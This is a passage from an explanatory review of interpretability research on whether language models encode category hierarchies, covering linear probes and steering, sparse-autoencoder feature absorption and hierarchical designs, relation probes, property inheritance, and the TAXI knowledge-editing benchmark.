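The matrix *W* contains derivatives, which measure how much each number in *o* changes in response to a small change in each number in *s*. Sakata and colleagues average *W* and *b* over eight examples.

They get a direction for "part of China" by approximately inverting the map. They take the hidden states at *China* in prompts about Chinese towns, compute *W*†(*o* − *b*) for each, average the results and scale the average to length 1. *W*† is an approximate inverse of *W* that keeps only the 160 strongest of its 4,096 dimensions, since a full inverse would amplify the weakest and noisiest ones. The resulting vector, *v*(China), gives the direction in which towns in China should lie in layer 12. To decode a new town, they take the inner product of its hidden state with each country's vector and pick the country with the highest value.

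The team applied this to five domains: places, people grouped by profession, organizations grouped by industry, organisms and research topics. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They derived the maps from one part of each hierarchy and tested them on another. For places, they derived the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

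In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the right parent 75% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 52% for research topics to 93% for organizations. A support vector machine, which finds the directions that best separate labelled examples, was right 55% of the time, even though its training included some of the test data. Using the average hidden state of each parent's children as its vector gave 40%. The other three models scored between 74% and 84% with the full method.

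As a control, the team shuffled the correct answers among items at the same depth, so that every town had the wrong country. Accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.7%. They conclude that the method does more than distinguish lower-level concepts from higher-level ones. This is true, but the original score already implied it, because all the candidates for a town's parent are countries and knowing the level would not help to choose between them. A method that is right 75% of the time can also score at most 25% once every label is false. The success on continents that were not used to derive the map is better evidence that the map captures something general.

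However, what it captures may not be specific to language models. Nava and Wyart note that in 2014 Fu and colleagues used linear maps to predict hypernyms from hyponyms in simple word vectors learned from co-occurrence.

### Steering along the same directions

Sakata and colleagues then steered the models with these vectors, using the edit that moves Paris from France to Germany. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent became more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 35% using the support vector machine's directions and 16% using averages. Random directions of the same length had this effect in 0.14% of cases, so general disruption of the model doesn't explain the result.

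The edits were not perfectly targeted either. When the team applied each one to an item that belonged to neither category, such as adding "Germany minus France" to a town in a third country, about 21% of previously correct answers became wrong.

Success also depends on which layers are edited. Editing only layers 1 to 10 worked in 40% of cases, compared with 4% for layers 12 to 21 and 0.2% for layers 21 to 30. By the middle layers, the model has probably already passed the information to later tokens, so changing the town's hidden state has little effect.

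Qwen3 14B showed the clearest gap between decoding and steering. Across all domains, not just organisms, decoding accuracy averaged 74%, but steering worked in only 35% of cases.

The format of the question seems to explain part of the gap between decoding and steering. The main experiments used multiple-choice prompts that list possible parents, while others used plain sentences of the form "X is part of Y" or "X is a Y". With plain sentences, decoding in Llama 3.1 8B rose only slightly, from 75% to 79%, but steering rose from 56% to 80%. Steering in Qwen3 8B rose from 47% to 72%. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, even the simple averages rose from 15% to 54%. A low steering score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the parent category. The model may rely on these directions when it completes a sentence and on something else when it compares listed options.

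Instruction tuning also lowers steering success more than decoding accuracy. In Meta's instruction-tuned versions of the two Llama models, decoding accuracy was 4 to 5 points lower than in the base models, and steering success was 7 to 10 points lower.

### One map or many

So far each domain had its own map for each step up the hierarchy. If a single map worked equally well everywhere, this would suggest that the model has one general operation for moving from a thing to its category. Sakata and colleagues compared four arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B:

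| Arrangement | Number of maps | Correct parent decoded | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map for everything | 1 | 66% | 36% |
| One per depth, shared by all domains | 3 | 69% | 38% |
| One per domain, shared by all depths | 5 | 72% | 51% |
| One per domain and depth | 12 | 75% | 56% |

A single map decodes most parents correctly, so the step from child to parent is partly shared across places, people and organisms. Steering depends much more on the domain. When the team tested a map from one domain on another, decoding often still worked, but steering success dropped sharply, in some cases almost to zero. This fits a result on parts and wholes that Cao and colleagues describe. Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked for a single direction from part to whole in the word vectors of LLaMA 2 7B and found one only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

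Depth mattered less than domain. Giving each depth its own map added only 2 or 3 points of steering success when the domains shared maps, and 5 when they did not. Within a domain, the step from a town to its country is apparently similar to the step from a region to its continent.

This is not evidence for level, the third question. A map that goes up one step from wherever it starts represents a relation between two concepts, but it need not represent how high either of them is. The comparison also shared only the maps, and the team still computed a separate vector for each parent category from labelled examples at its own depth.

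### Whether region and continent follow the country

Sakata and colleagues tested whether a model's facts about country and continent are connected. They edited only the model's fact about which country a town is in, then asked it for the town's country, region and continent in separate prompts. Each prompt contained eight worked examples showing which level of answer to give.

In one successful case they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then preferred Morocco to Israel, Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia, although the team had constructed the edit from the two countries alone. If the new country is in the same region as the old one, the region and continent should stay the same. These are the results for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B:

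| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| On another continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

"Changed" means the new answer became more probable than the old one, and "kept" means the original answer stayed the most probable option.

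Without an edit, the new answer almost never beat the old one, so the intervention must have caused most of the changes. The high rates of keeping the region and continent are less informative, because an edit that does nothing also keeps them. The simple averages rarely changed anything, yet they kept the right region or continent 86% to 87% of the time. Many of the main method's edits also had no effect. Over all five domains, 65% of the attempted changes in Llama 3.1 8B failed, and in 86% of those failures the model's top answer was the same as before.

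In the bottom row of the table, the continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in 30%, so for at least a third of the places the continent changed and the country did not. This would not be expected if the model derived the continent from the country. The gap is wider in Qwen3 14B, where the country changed in 2% of cases, the region in 45% and the continent in 51%. When the team moved organisms to a different class in the same model, the class changed in 80% of cases but the direct parent in only 2%.

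The multiple-choice format may account for some of this. A model is unlikely to answer "Morocco" if Morocco is not among the options, however well the edit worked. There is also a simple geometric explanation. The vectors for Morocco, Ghana and other African countries probably share a component, much as the vectors for *bird* and *fish* share an animal component in Park and colleagues' work. Subtracting Israel and adding Morocco would then push the town's representation towards Africa directly, without the model inferring anything from the new country. One could test this by removing the shared African component from the edit and checking whether the continent still changes.

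Sakata and colleagues claim only that the edits have effects consistent with the hierarchy on average. They do not claim that the model rewrites the whole chain for any one town or passes the change up step by step. The success rate varied between domains and, averaged over all of them, ranged from 30% to 45% depending on the model.

Even on the cautious reading, the test adds to the evidence from decoding. An edit built from countries changes both the country and the continent, so the model is unlikely to store them as entirely separate facts. The test is weaker evidence on order, because a component shared by Morocco and Africa does not show which contains the other. Editing the continent alone would help test this. If the model represents the order, moving Tiberias to Africa should make Israel improbable, while moving it to Lebanon should leave Asia in place.

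### Depth and distance as quantities

Evidence that a model represents taxonomic level would have to come from something that varies with depth in the taxonomy. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) trained a linear probe on BERT to predict how deep a word lies in WordNet and how many steps separate two words. About 20 dimensions were enough to predict both accurately. Cao and colleagues caution that the study considered only words that occur in the same sentence, which could help the probe. Word frequency is again a possible confound.

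When Sakata and colleagues plotted the category vectors within one branch, the two main axes of variation often separated the levels, which suggests that the vectors also reflect depth. But the team used a different map to compute the vectors at each level, and that alone could explain the separation.

They also compared the overall shape of the vectors in different domains using persistent homology, which records how clusters and loops appear as points are linked at increasing distances. The five hierarchies resembled one another more than they resembled nouns from ordinary text. The processing again differed, however, because the nouns' vectors came straight from the hidden states without passing through a map.

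Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, avoided the problem of word frequency by using trees with random labels. Each prompt drew a small tree of three or seven numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. The main model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason step by step before answering. The team took the hidden states *x* at the node numbers in its final answer, reduced them to ten dimensions and fitted two probes:

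- depth of node *i* ≈ *a* · *x*ᵢ + *c*
- distance between nodes *i* and *j* ≈ ‖*B*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖

The probes learned the vector *a*, the constant *c* and the matrix *B*. Both probes worked well on new examples, especially in layers 25 to 35, and worked better when the model had solved the problem correctly. Deleting the six dimensions that the probes used lowered the model's accuracy about as much as deleting the six directions along which its hidden states varied most while it reasoned. So these dimensions matter for the task, but the comparison doesn't show that this is because they encode depth or distance.

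The team then tested the same probes on trees three or four levels deep. The distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depths at only 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance can be read from the relative positions of two nodes, while depth requires a stable reference to the root.

A simpler possibility is that the distance probe detects positions in the written answer, since two nodes three steps apart along a shortest path in the tree are also three places apart in the answer. Such a probe would work just as well on deeper trees. Half of the problems also asked for a detour through a third node, which partly breaks this match when the path doubles back. The team's comparison with shuffled labels does not rule out this explanation.

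Predictions of depth were better than predictions of distance on other tasks. On questions about leaves and common ancestors from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks, depth predictions reached a correlation of 0.91 and distance predictions 0.37. For the steps of mathematical solutions, the correlations were 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance. The results for depth depend heavily on the task. They also concern trees that the model reads in the prompt or builds as it reasons. A model could keep track of depth in such a tree without having stored the fact that *animal* is more general than *dog*.

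Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) studied stored knowledge in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*. They took 35,352 noun meanings from WordNet, recorded a model's hidden states for the corresponding words, and fitted a projection to 200 dimensions so that squared distances between words would match the number of WordNet steps between them as closely as possible. On words not used in the fitting, the correlation was about 0.41 for Llama 2 13B. In the Pythia family of open research models, it rose with size, from 0.12 at 70 million parameters to 0.29 at 1.4 billion. Scores peaked in the middle layers, so the models seem to develop this structure as they process a word rather than carry it over from the input vectors.

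Part of such a correlation can come from the form of the words, since pairs like *dog* and *hunting dog* are close in WordNet and also share a word. The team's speech models give some idea of the size of this effect. One trained on English speech scored 0.15, a model of the same size trained on French scored 0.13, and smaller ones trained only on music scored 0.07 to 0.08. The larger text models scored well above this, so they encode something about taxonomic distance.

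As with co-occurrence, however, distance alone does not show which of two words is more general. A perfect distance probe would give a word's depth as its distance from the root of the tree, but a correlation of 0.41 is far from perfect. Orhan and colleagues also did not alter the hidden states to test whether the output would change.

The team tested a prediction from the theory of Saxe and colleagues, that networks learn broad categories before narrow ones, but the size of a category did not predict when it emerged in training. The model did not separate the main groups of mammals, such as primates and rodents, before it separated dogs from cats. The team seems to have run this analysis on a speech model, which had learned little of the taxonomy, so the result is only weak evidence against the prediction for text models.

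### Only facts the model gets right

These results don't directly address certainty, the fourth question. Sakata and colleagues used a multiple-choice test to filter out items the model did not know. For Llama 3.1 8B, 25,037 of about 28,000 places at the lowest level passed, but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics did. The discarded items are the most likely to include cases where the model knows the continent but not the country. Some uncertain items probably remain, because the model could pass the test by guessing, but the results do not separate them from the rest.

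The method's errors on the remaining items, such as the one about Leping, are errors of the probe and not evidence of partial knowledge. For the New York Times Company, it similarly returned the wrong specific category, "consumer goods company", and the right broader one, "company". There are far fewer continents than countries, so a noisy probe will get the continent right more often even if the model is equally certain of both. In other errors, the narrower category is right and the broader one is wrong. The method correctly placed dolphins among the Cetacea, the order of whales and dolphins, but put them under fish instead of mammals.

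Steering worked slightly better for well-known names. Its success correlated at 0.13 to 0.22 with Wikipedia page views for the item and its new parent, which the team used as a rough measure of how often the names occur in training data. This could mean that models represent obscure places less clearly even when they answer correctly. Testing whether a place's country is represented less clearly than its continent would require applying the same maps to the discarded places and comparing the result at each level with the model's answers at that level.

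## Category features found by sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find categories that researchers have chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their features from unlabelled hidden states, so any "animal" feature an SAE learned would not come from WordNet's labels. However, the usual way of training SAEs makes them less likely to learn general features.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

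An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state *h* into a long list of feature values *f*, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation *ĥ* of the hidden state:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The list is much longer than the hidden state. For example, Gemma 2 2B has hidden states of 2,304 numbers, and researchers have trained SAEs with 65,536 features on them. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over hundreds of millions of tokens:

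loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total value of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the few dozen largest feature values for each token.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. An ideal feature for "animal" would be active at every token about an animal and at no others, and its decoder vector would match the model's own direction for animals. At the word *dog*, both this feature and a "dog" feature should be active. Researchers usually name a feature after reading the texts in which it is most active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *A is for Absorption* that this can mislead, because such texts don't show where the feature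 should have been active but was not.

### Feature absorption

Suppose a model has a direction *a* for "animal" and a direction *e* for "elephant", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Every elephant is an animal, so the hidden state at *elephant* is *a* + *e*, while the hidden state at some other animal is just *a*. An SAE can reconstruct both perfectly in two ways:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
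|---|---|---|
| Animal feature: encoder, decoder | *a*, *a* | *a* − *e*, *a* |
| Elephant feature: encoder, decoder | *e*, *e* | *e*, *e* + *a* |
| Animal and elephant features at another animal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Animal and elephant features at an elephant | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

In the right-hand column, the animal feature now in effect means "any animal except an elephant". It is off for elephants because the inner product of *a* − *e* and *a* + *e* is 1 − 1 = 0. The elephant feature compensates by adding *a* as well as *e*.

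If 5% of tokens are about elephants and 20% are about other animals, the feature values add up to 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30 per token with separate features, but only 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.25 with absorption. Both reconstruct the input equally well, so training favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove this more generally. If the elephant feature takes over a fraction δ of the animal direction, the sum is 0.05(2 − δ) + 0.20, which keeps falling until δ reaches 1. The incentive remains in the many SAEs that restrict decoder vectors to length 1. The elephant feature then needs a value of √2 to produce *a* + *e*, and the sum is 0.27, still below 0.30.

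The same team trained an SAE on artificial data with four directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only with another, at the frequencies in the elephant example, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Absorption was sometimes partial. For example, when the strength of the general direction varied a little, the general feature could stay active in the specific case, but at 0.22 instead of 1. So a weak "animal" feature at *elephant* doesn't mean that the model is less sure that an elephant is an animal.

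Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using spelling, because first letters are easy to label. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one SAE feature was active at most tokens that start with S but not at *short*, where a feature specific to that word was active instead. Deleting the "short" feature made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter, but deleting it had no significant effect if they first removed its "starts with S" component. So the model represented that *short* starts with S, but the SAE had moved this information into the "short" feature. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

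These rates are for spelling, and the rate for categories such as *animal* could be different. But the incentive exists wherever one concept implies another. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of an SAE that would tend to learn one feature for India and another for "Asia except India". An "Asia" feature might also be inactive on Leping because a "China" feature already supplies the Asian component. In that case, the inactive feature would not show whether the model places Leping in Asia.

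### Feature splitting in larger dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) traces a general feature through sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of increasing size, with dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 features. The SAEs were trained on a small model that had been trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature covered female words such as *she*, *girl*, *Lily* and *Sue*. In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on *Lily* or *Sue*, and each of those names had its own feature.

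In other cases, the general feature disappears. A feature for punctuation marks, for example, may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. This is feature splitting, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines as a set of narrow features that together cover what a broad one covered, with almost no overlap. It is often less of a problem than absorption, because the narrow features may still be easy to find. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a "starts with L" feature that had split into one for capital L and another for lowercase l.

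When an SAE splits a general feature into narrower ones, the general information remains in the narrow features' decoder vectors. The vector for a comma, for example, has to include whatever the model represents about punctuation in general. Training a second SAE on these decoder vectors can partly recover the general information. In one such experiment, a feature for Einstein broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

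The reverse can happen too, with several specific concepts sharing one general feature. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when this is the cheaper solution. Suppose that *k* related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, occur together, and that each consists of a shared direction plus a component of its own with length α. Suppose also that each active feature costs λ, whatever its value. Separate features then cost λ*k*, while a single shared feature costs λ plus a squared error of α²*k*. The shared feature is cheaper if

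λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

For three fruits, the threshold is 1.5α². The researcher's choice of λ therefore partly determines whether the dictionary contains a feature for "fruit" or separate features for "apple", "banana" and "pear".

So failing to find a general feature is weak evidence that a model lacks the category. The artificial data included the general direction by design, but the SAE still missed it in some cases where it applied. Finding a general feature is more informative, especially if it also affects the output. When Zhang added shared directions to a language model's hidden states, words for the parent category became more likely, and reversing the directions reversed the effect. Random directions had no such effect. This is evidence for membership, the first of the four questions, but it doesn't show that the model represents "fruit" as more general than "apple".

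### Autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

Several designs try to keep the general features. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, consist of several dictionaries, each contained in the next. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the hidden state on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every size *m*:

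loss = Σₘ ‖*h* − *ĥ*ₘ‖²

Suppose the smallest dictionary has an "animal" feature but no "elephant" feature. Its reconstruction of *elephant* can then no longer rely on the elephant feature. The squared error is 1 if the animal feature is active at *elephant*, because only *e* is missing, and 2 if it is off, because both directions are missing.

On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 in the spelling test, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed an average of one feature per first letter, while the standard SAE needed three. The drawbacks were fairly small. Its reconstruction captured 70% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 72% for the standard SAE, and training took about 50% longer.

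*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with parent and child features built into its architecture. The design follows Park and colleagues' idea that a category's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement. A top-level SAE contains the general features, and each of these has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 more specific features. A specific feature can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active child. Because the network skips the children of inactive parents, the extra level adds little computation.

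The team trained this SAE on a billion hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. One version reconstructed the hidden states as well as a standard SAE that required four times as much computation. It also showed less absorption. To test whether its features carried over between languages, the team translated 1,000 passages and compared the eight most active features at the last token. For English and French, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 features appeared in only one language, compared with 9.8 for a standard SAE. The gain is modest, and the team reports that some features remain hard to interpret.

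Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change how the encoder chooses features. Instead of computing all the values at once, it uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing:

1. Find the feature whose decoder vector has the largest inner product with the hidden state.
2. Subtract that feature's contribution.
3. Repeat with what is left.

Once the encoder has subtracted "animal", the remainder has no component in that direction, so the next feature has to describe what distinguishes this animal from others. However, the procedure still allows merged features. If the dictionary contained the direction *a* + *e*, the encoder would choose it first for an elephant, because it fits better than either part alone.

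Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Standard SAEs merged the children with their parents. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided this but made siblings look like opposites. Matching pursuit recovered the correct directions when siblings were unrelated or moderately similar, and did worse when they were very similar. Most of the other experiments used image models. The only language model was a small one trained on children's stories, and the tests on it measured reconstruction and feature overlap, not whether the SAE had found categories.

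### Whether these designs discover a hierarchy

None of these results shows by itself that the hierarchy comes from the language model. Muchane's design forces every specific feature to have a parent, so it would produce a two-level hierarchy even from data that has none. Its better reconstruction isn't strong evidence either, because a version with about 16,000 parents and 16 children each has roughly 260,000 specific features, far more than the total in the standard SAEs it was compared with. A useful control would give each parent the same number of specific features but assign them at random.

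The content of the features is more informative, because the design doesn't dictate which features go under which. Muchane and colleagues found "what", "where" and "who" beneath a feature for question words, Stanford beneath one for the Bay Area, and "engagement" and "divorce" beneath one for marriage. These groupings make sense, but not all of them are taxonomic, because Stanford is part of the Bay Area and a divorce is not a kind of marriage. A parent feature here seems to represent something like a topic, which would also fit Nava and Wyart's finding that related words occur together in text.

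Matryoshka SAEs impose less structure. They reward features that are useful in a small dictionary, and the data determine which features these are. But a feature can be useful because it is frequent rather than general, so its position in the dictionary doesn't measure its taxonomic level. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), retraining the SAE is also not guaranteed to produce the same features. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that earlier hierarchical SAEs, including the Matryoshka and matching pursuit versions, don't identify a feature's parent.

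Absorption may offer a way to discover such links. It makes the general feature's encoder avoid the specific case, while the specific feature's decoder gains the general direction. The pattern is asymmetric, since "elephant" absorbs "animal" and not the other way round. Chanin and colleagues suggest using it to recover hierarchies from ordinary SAEs, though they note that other causes could produce a similar mismatch between encoder and decoder. If this worked, it would provide evidence about order, the second question, because nobody had built that order into the method.

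In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested how well current SAE designs recover a known hierarchy. They generated artificial hidden states from 16,384 known directions, about two thirds of them arranged in trees, and trained SAEs with 4,096 features. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active exactly when its direction is present. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with about 0.88, while probes trained with labels reached 0.97. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but matched the true directions poorly, so its success on 20 concepts did not carry over. Chanin (2025) also tried the method on Gemma 2 2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, where it again reconstructed well but scored poorly on other tests. Newer designs may have exceeded 0.88. The LessWrong post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes SAEs with high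 F1 scores on artificial data, although one commenter noted that their decoder vectors were still some way from the true directions.

As of late 2026, researchers still disagree about why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fall short. Costa and colleagues blame the assumption that every concept is a separate, linearly readable direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in effect reply that SAEs fail even on data where this assumption holds, so SAE designs and training need to improve first. Both positions imply that an SAE's dictionary is not a complete list of a model's categories, and that where labels exist, as they do for WordNet, a probe usually detects categories better.

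### Features for "more general" and "more specific"

The features so far stand for particular categories, but Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, looked for features of the relation between two words. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two much smaller models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations: synonymy (*happy*, *joyful*), antonymy (*happy*, *sad*), hypernymy (*dog*, *animal*) and hyponymy (*dog*, *beagle*). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected".

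They then averaged the hidden states over each sentence, trained a linear probe to tell the five types apart, and tested it on words left out of training. Accuracy rose with model size. The information was spread over many layers, with no clear peak, and was usually stronger in a layer's full output than in its parts.

To find out which SAE features mattered, they trained a second probe on the SAE's feature values and picked those with the largest weights, 256 out of 32,768 for Llama. They intervened in two ways. Adding a relation's features to sentences with unrelated words tested whether the features were sufficient to make the probe report the relation. Setting them to zero in sentences where the relation was present tested whether they were necessary. These are the results for Llama:

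| Relation | Accuracy of first probe (average over layers) | Rise in pairs given this label after adding features | Pairs that lost the correct label after deletion | Change in the probe's margin after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 91% | 79 points | 62% | −0.49 |
| Hyponymy | 80% | 75 points | 41% | −0.94 |
| Synonymy | 72% | 66 points | 24% | −0.35 |
| Hypernymy | 66% | 69 points | 35% | −0.18 |

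The margin is the probe's score for the correct relation minus its highest score for an incorrect relation, in standardized units. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth as large an effect. The effects were weak or unstable in the two smaller models.

Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, because adding hypernymy features has a large effect while deleting them has a small one. They argue that hyponymy depends on a compact set of features and is easier to disrupt. The margins support both claims and show the same pattern in the smaller models. The labels support them much less. Deletion removed the correct label from 35% of hypernym pairs and 41% of hyponym pairs, a modest difference, and from an even smaller share of synonym pairs. The count also includes only pairs the probe labelled correctly before deletion, so a relation that is harder to recognize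 has fewer correct labels to lose.

Diera and Scherp found a second asymmetry by swapping the two words in each test pair, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs that started as hypernyms and from 89% to 65% for pairs that started as hyponyms. They take this as further evidence that hypernymy is the more robust relation. But the correct label for a reversed hypernym pair is "hyponymy", so the 81% measures how well the probe recognizes hyponymy in reversed pairs, and the 65% how well it recognizes hypernymy. This suggests that hyponymy is the more robust relation. Which order each label refers to is also not entirely clear, because the paper calls *dog*, *animal* hypernymy in one example and *animal*, *dog* hypernymy in another.

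The same test gives better evidence about order. A probe that ignored the order of the two words would give a pair the same label in either order, so it would get at most 12% of the reversed pairs right. Llama's hidden states must therefore contain information about which word is more general. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

The redundancy of hypernymy doesn't support the conclusion that general knowledge is more robust than specific knowledge, so that a model with a damaged or faint memory of Leping would lose the country before the continent. Hypernym and hyponym pairs both consist of one general word and one specific word, and they differ only in which comes first, so neither set tests whether the model has more knowledge of animals than of beagles. Diera and Scherp also measured every effect on their probe, not on Llama's answers, and they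 make no claim about those answers. The redundancy could also come from the SAE, since absorption and splitting can spread one general direction over many specific features. Deleting 256 of them would then leave many others that carry the same information.

A direct test would use places whose country and continent the model identifies correctly. It would add increasing amounts of noise to the hidden state at the place's name and record whether the model gets the country or the continent wrong first. Both questions would need the same number of answer options so that the continent isn't easier to guess.

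## Editing a category and testing what follows

Suppose a model stores the fact that dogs bark with the category *dog*, and infers that pitbulls bark from the fact that they are dogs. Editing the model to treat pitbulls as cats should then make it predict that they meow. Similarly, if it infers that someone was born in Germany from the fact that they were born in Munich, changing the city to Lyon should change the country to France. If the sound or the country stays the same, the model may have stored each fact separately.

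Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model, usually by altering some of the weights, without retraining the whole model. Researchers developed it to correct errors and outdated facts, but the other facts that change after an edit are also evidence of how the model connects them. Sakata and colleagues applied the same logic to hidden states in their ancestor test, in which changing a town's country sometimes changed its continent.

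### Property inheritance without editing

An edit can spread from a category to its members only if the model already infers a member's properties from its category. Psychologists call this inference property inheritance. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested for it with an invented property, because a model may have read that robins fly rather than inferred it. They asked models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

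When people judge whether a property of birds also applies to robins, they rely partly on similarity, although logically it only matters whether a robin is a bird. In 1998 Steven Sloman found that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that penguins are birds. He suggested that people compare concepts instead of consulting a stored taxonomy.

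To separate the two influences, Rodriguez and colleagues used 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, and another 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were similar to the category, such as a bee for *bird*, and half were dissimilar, such as a cabinet. The team measured similarity from the contexts in which words occur and, separately, from people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out.

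Four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered 79% to 90% of the pairs correctly; guessing would score 50%. "Yes" also became more probable as similarity rose, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 for the text-based measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for the one based on human judgments. These correlations probably overstate the effect of similarity, because they pool members with non-members, and members tend to be more similar to their category. When the team separated the two groups, the models still mostly favoured "Yes" for dissimilar members and "No" for similar non-members, but by smaller margins.

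The team then looked for the part of the hidden state that carries the judgment "B is a kind of A". Their method, distributed alignment search, works as follows:

1. Run the model on two prompts that differ only in their nouns, such as one about birds and orchids (answer "No") and one about birds and robins (answer "Yes").
2. Choose a layer and a token, and copy part of the second prompt's hidden state into the first. The part is a subspace, meaning a limited set of directions.
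3. Adjust the subspace in training until the copied part changes the first answer as predicted, here from "No" to "Yes".
4. Test the same subspace on new pairs of prompts.

At the best location, the swap gave the predicted answer in 80% to 90% of new cases. The effect was strongest around the last token of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral 7B. A flexible search can find effects that have little to do with the task, so the team also trained the search to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No", and this always worked less well.

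The success rate on dissimilar members and similar non-members fell to between 63% and 67% with the human measure of similarity, and to between 81% and 85% with the other measure. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of taxonomy and similarity are entangled. But some of the drop may simply reflect errors the models already made without any swap, many of which similarity explained, because the test counts a swap as a failure whenever the answer departs from the true taxonomy.

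These models therefore use something like category membership when they extend a new property. But similarity makes the results of an edit harder to interpret. Calling a pitbull a cat does not make it less similar to other dogs, so a model could use its categories and still expect the pitbull to bark.

### Turning a pitbull into a cat

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) is a benchmark of 976 edits that each move a subject to a new category. It has 41 categories in six groups (animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments), with four subjects in each category. Every edit stays within a group, so a pitbull might become a cat but not a trumpet. The editing method receives only the new category, and 9,168 multiple-choice questions then test the model on the subjects' properties. After an edit that makes a Siamese a kind of dog, one question asks which sound a Siamese makes,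 with the options *bark*, *chirp*, *meow* and *moo*.

The benchmark has four main measures:

- Edit success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new category.
- Property success is the share of property questions that the model answers in line with the new category.
- Consistency is property success for properties that should change, such as barking when a dog becomes a cat.
- Invariance is property success for properties that should stay the same, such as having four legs.

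Powell and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B in three ways. Fine-tuning continued ordinary training on the new fact. ROME (rank-one model editing) changed the weights of one layer so that the subject's name would lead to the new answer. The third method put the fact in the prompt, as in "Imagine that a pitbull was a kind of cat", without changing the weights. For comparison, 19 people answered 100 questions each.

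| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Edit in the prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
| Property success | 24% | 31% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Consistency | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Invariance | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Random guessing would give a property success of about 25%. Fine-tuning almost always changed the category but left consistency at the level of chance. ROME tripled consistency to 43%, although it had no information about properties. That figure includes the 22% of edits that failed. If consistency for those was 14%, as in the unedited model, it was about 51% for the successful edits, slightly higher than for edits in the prompt.

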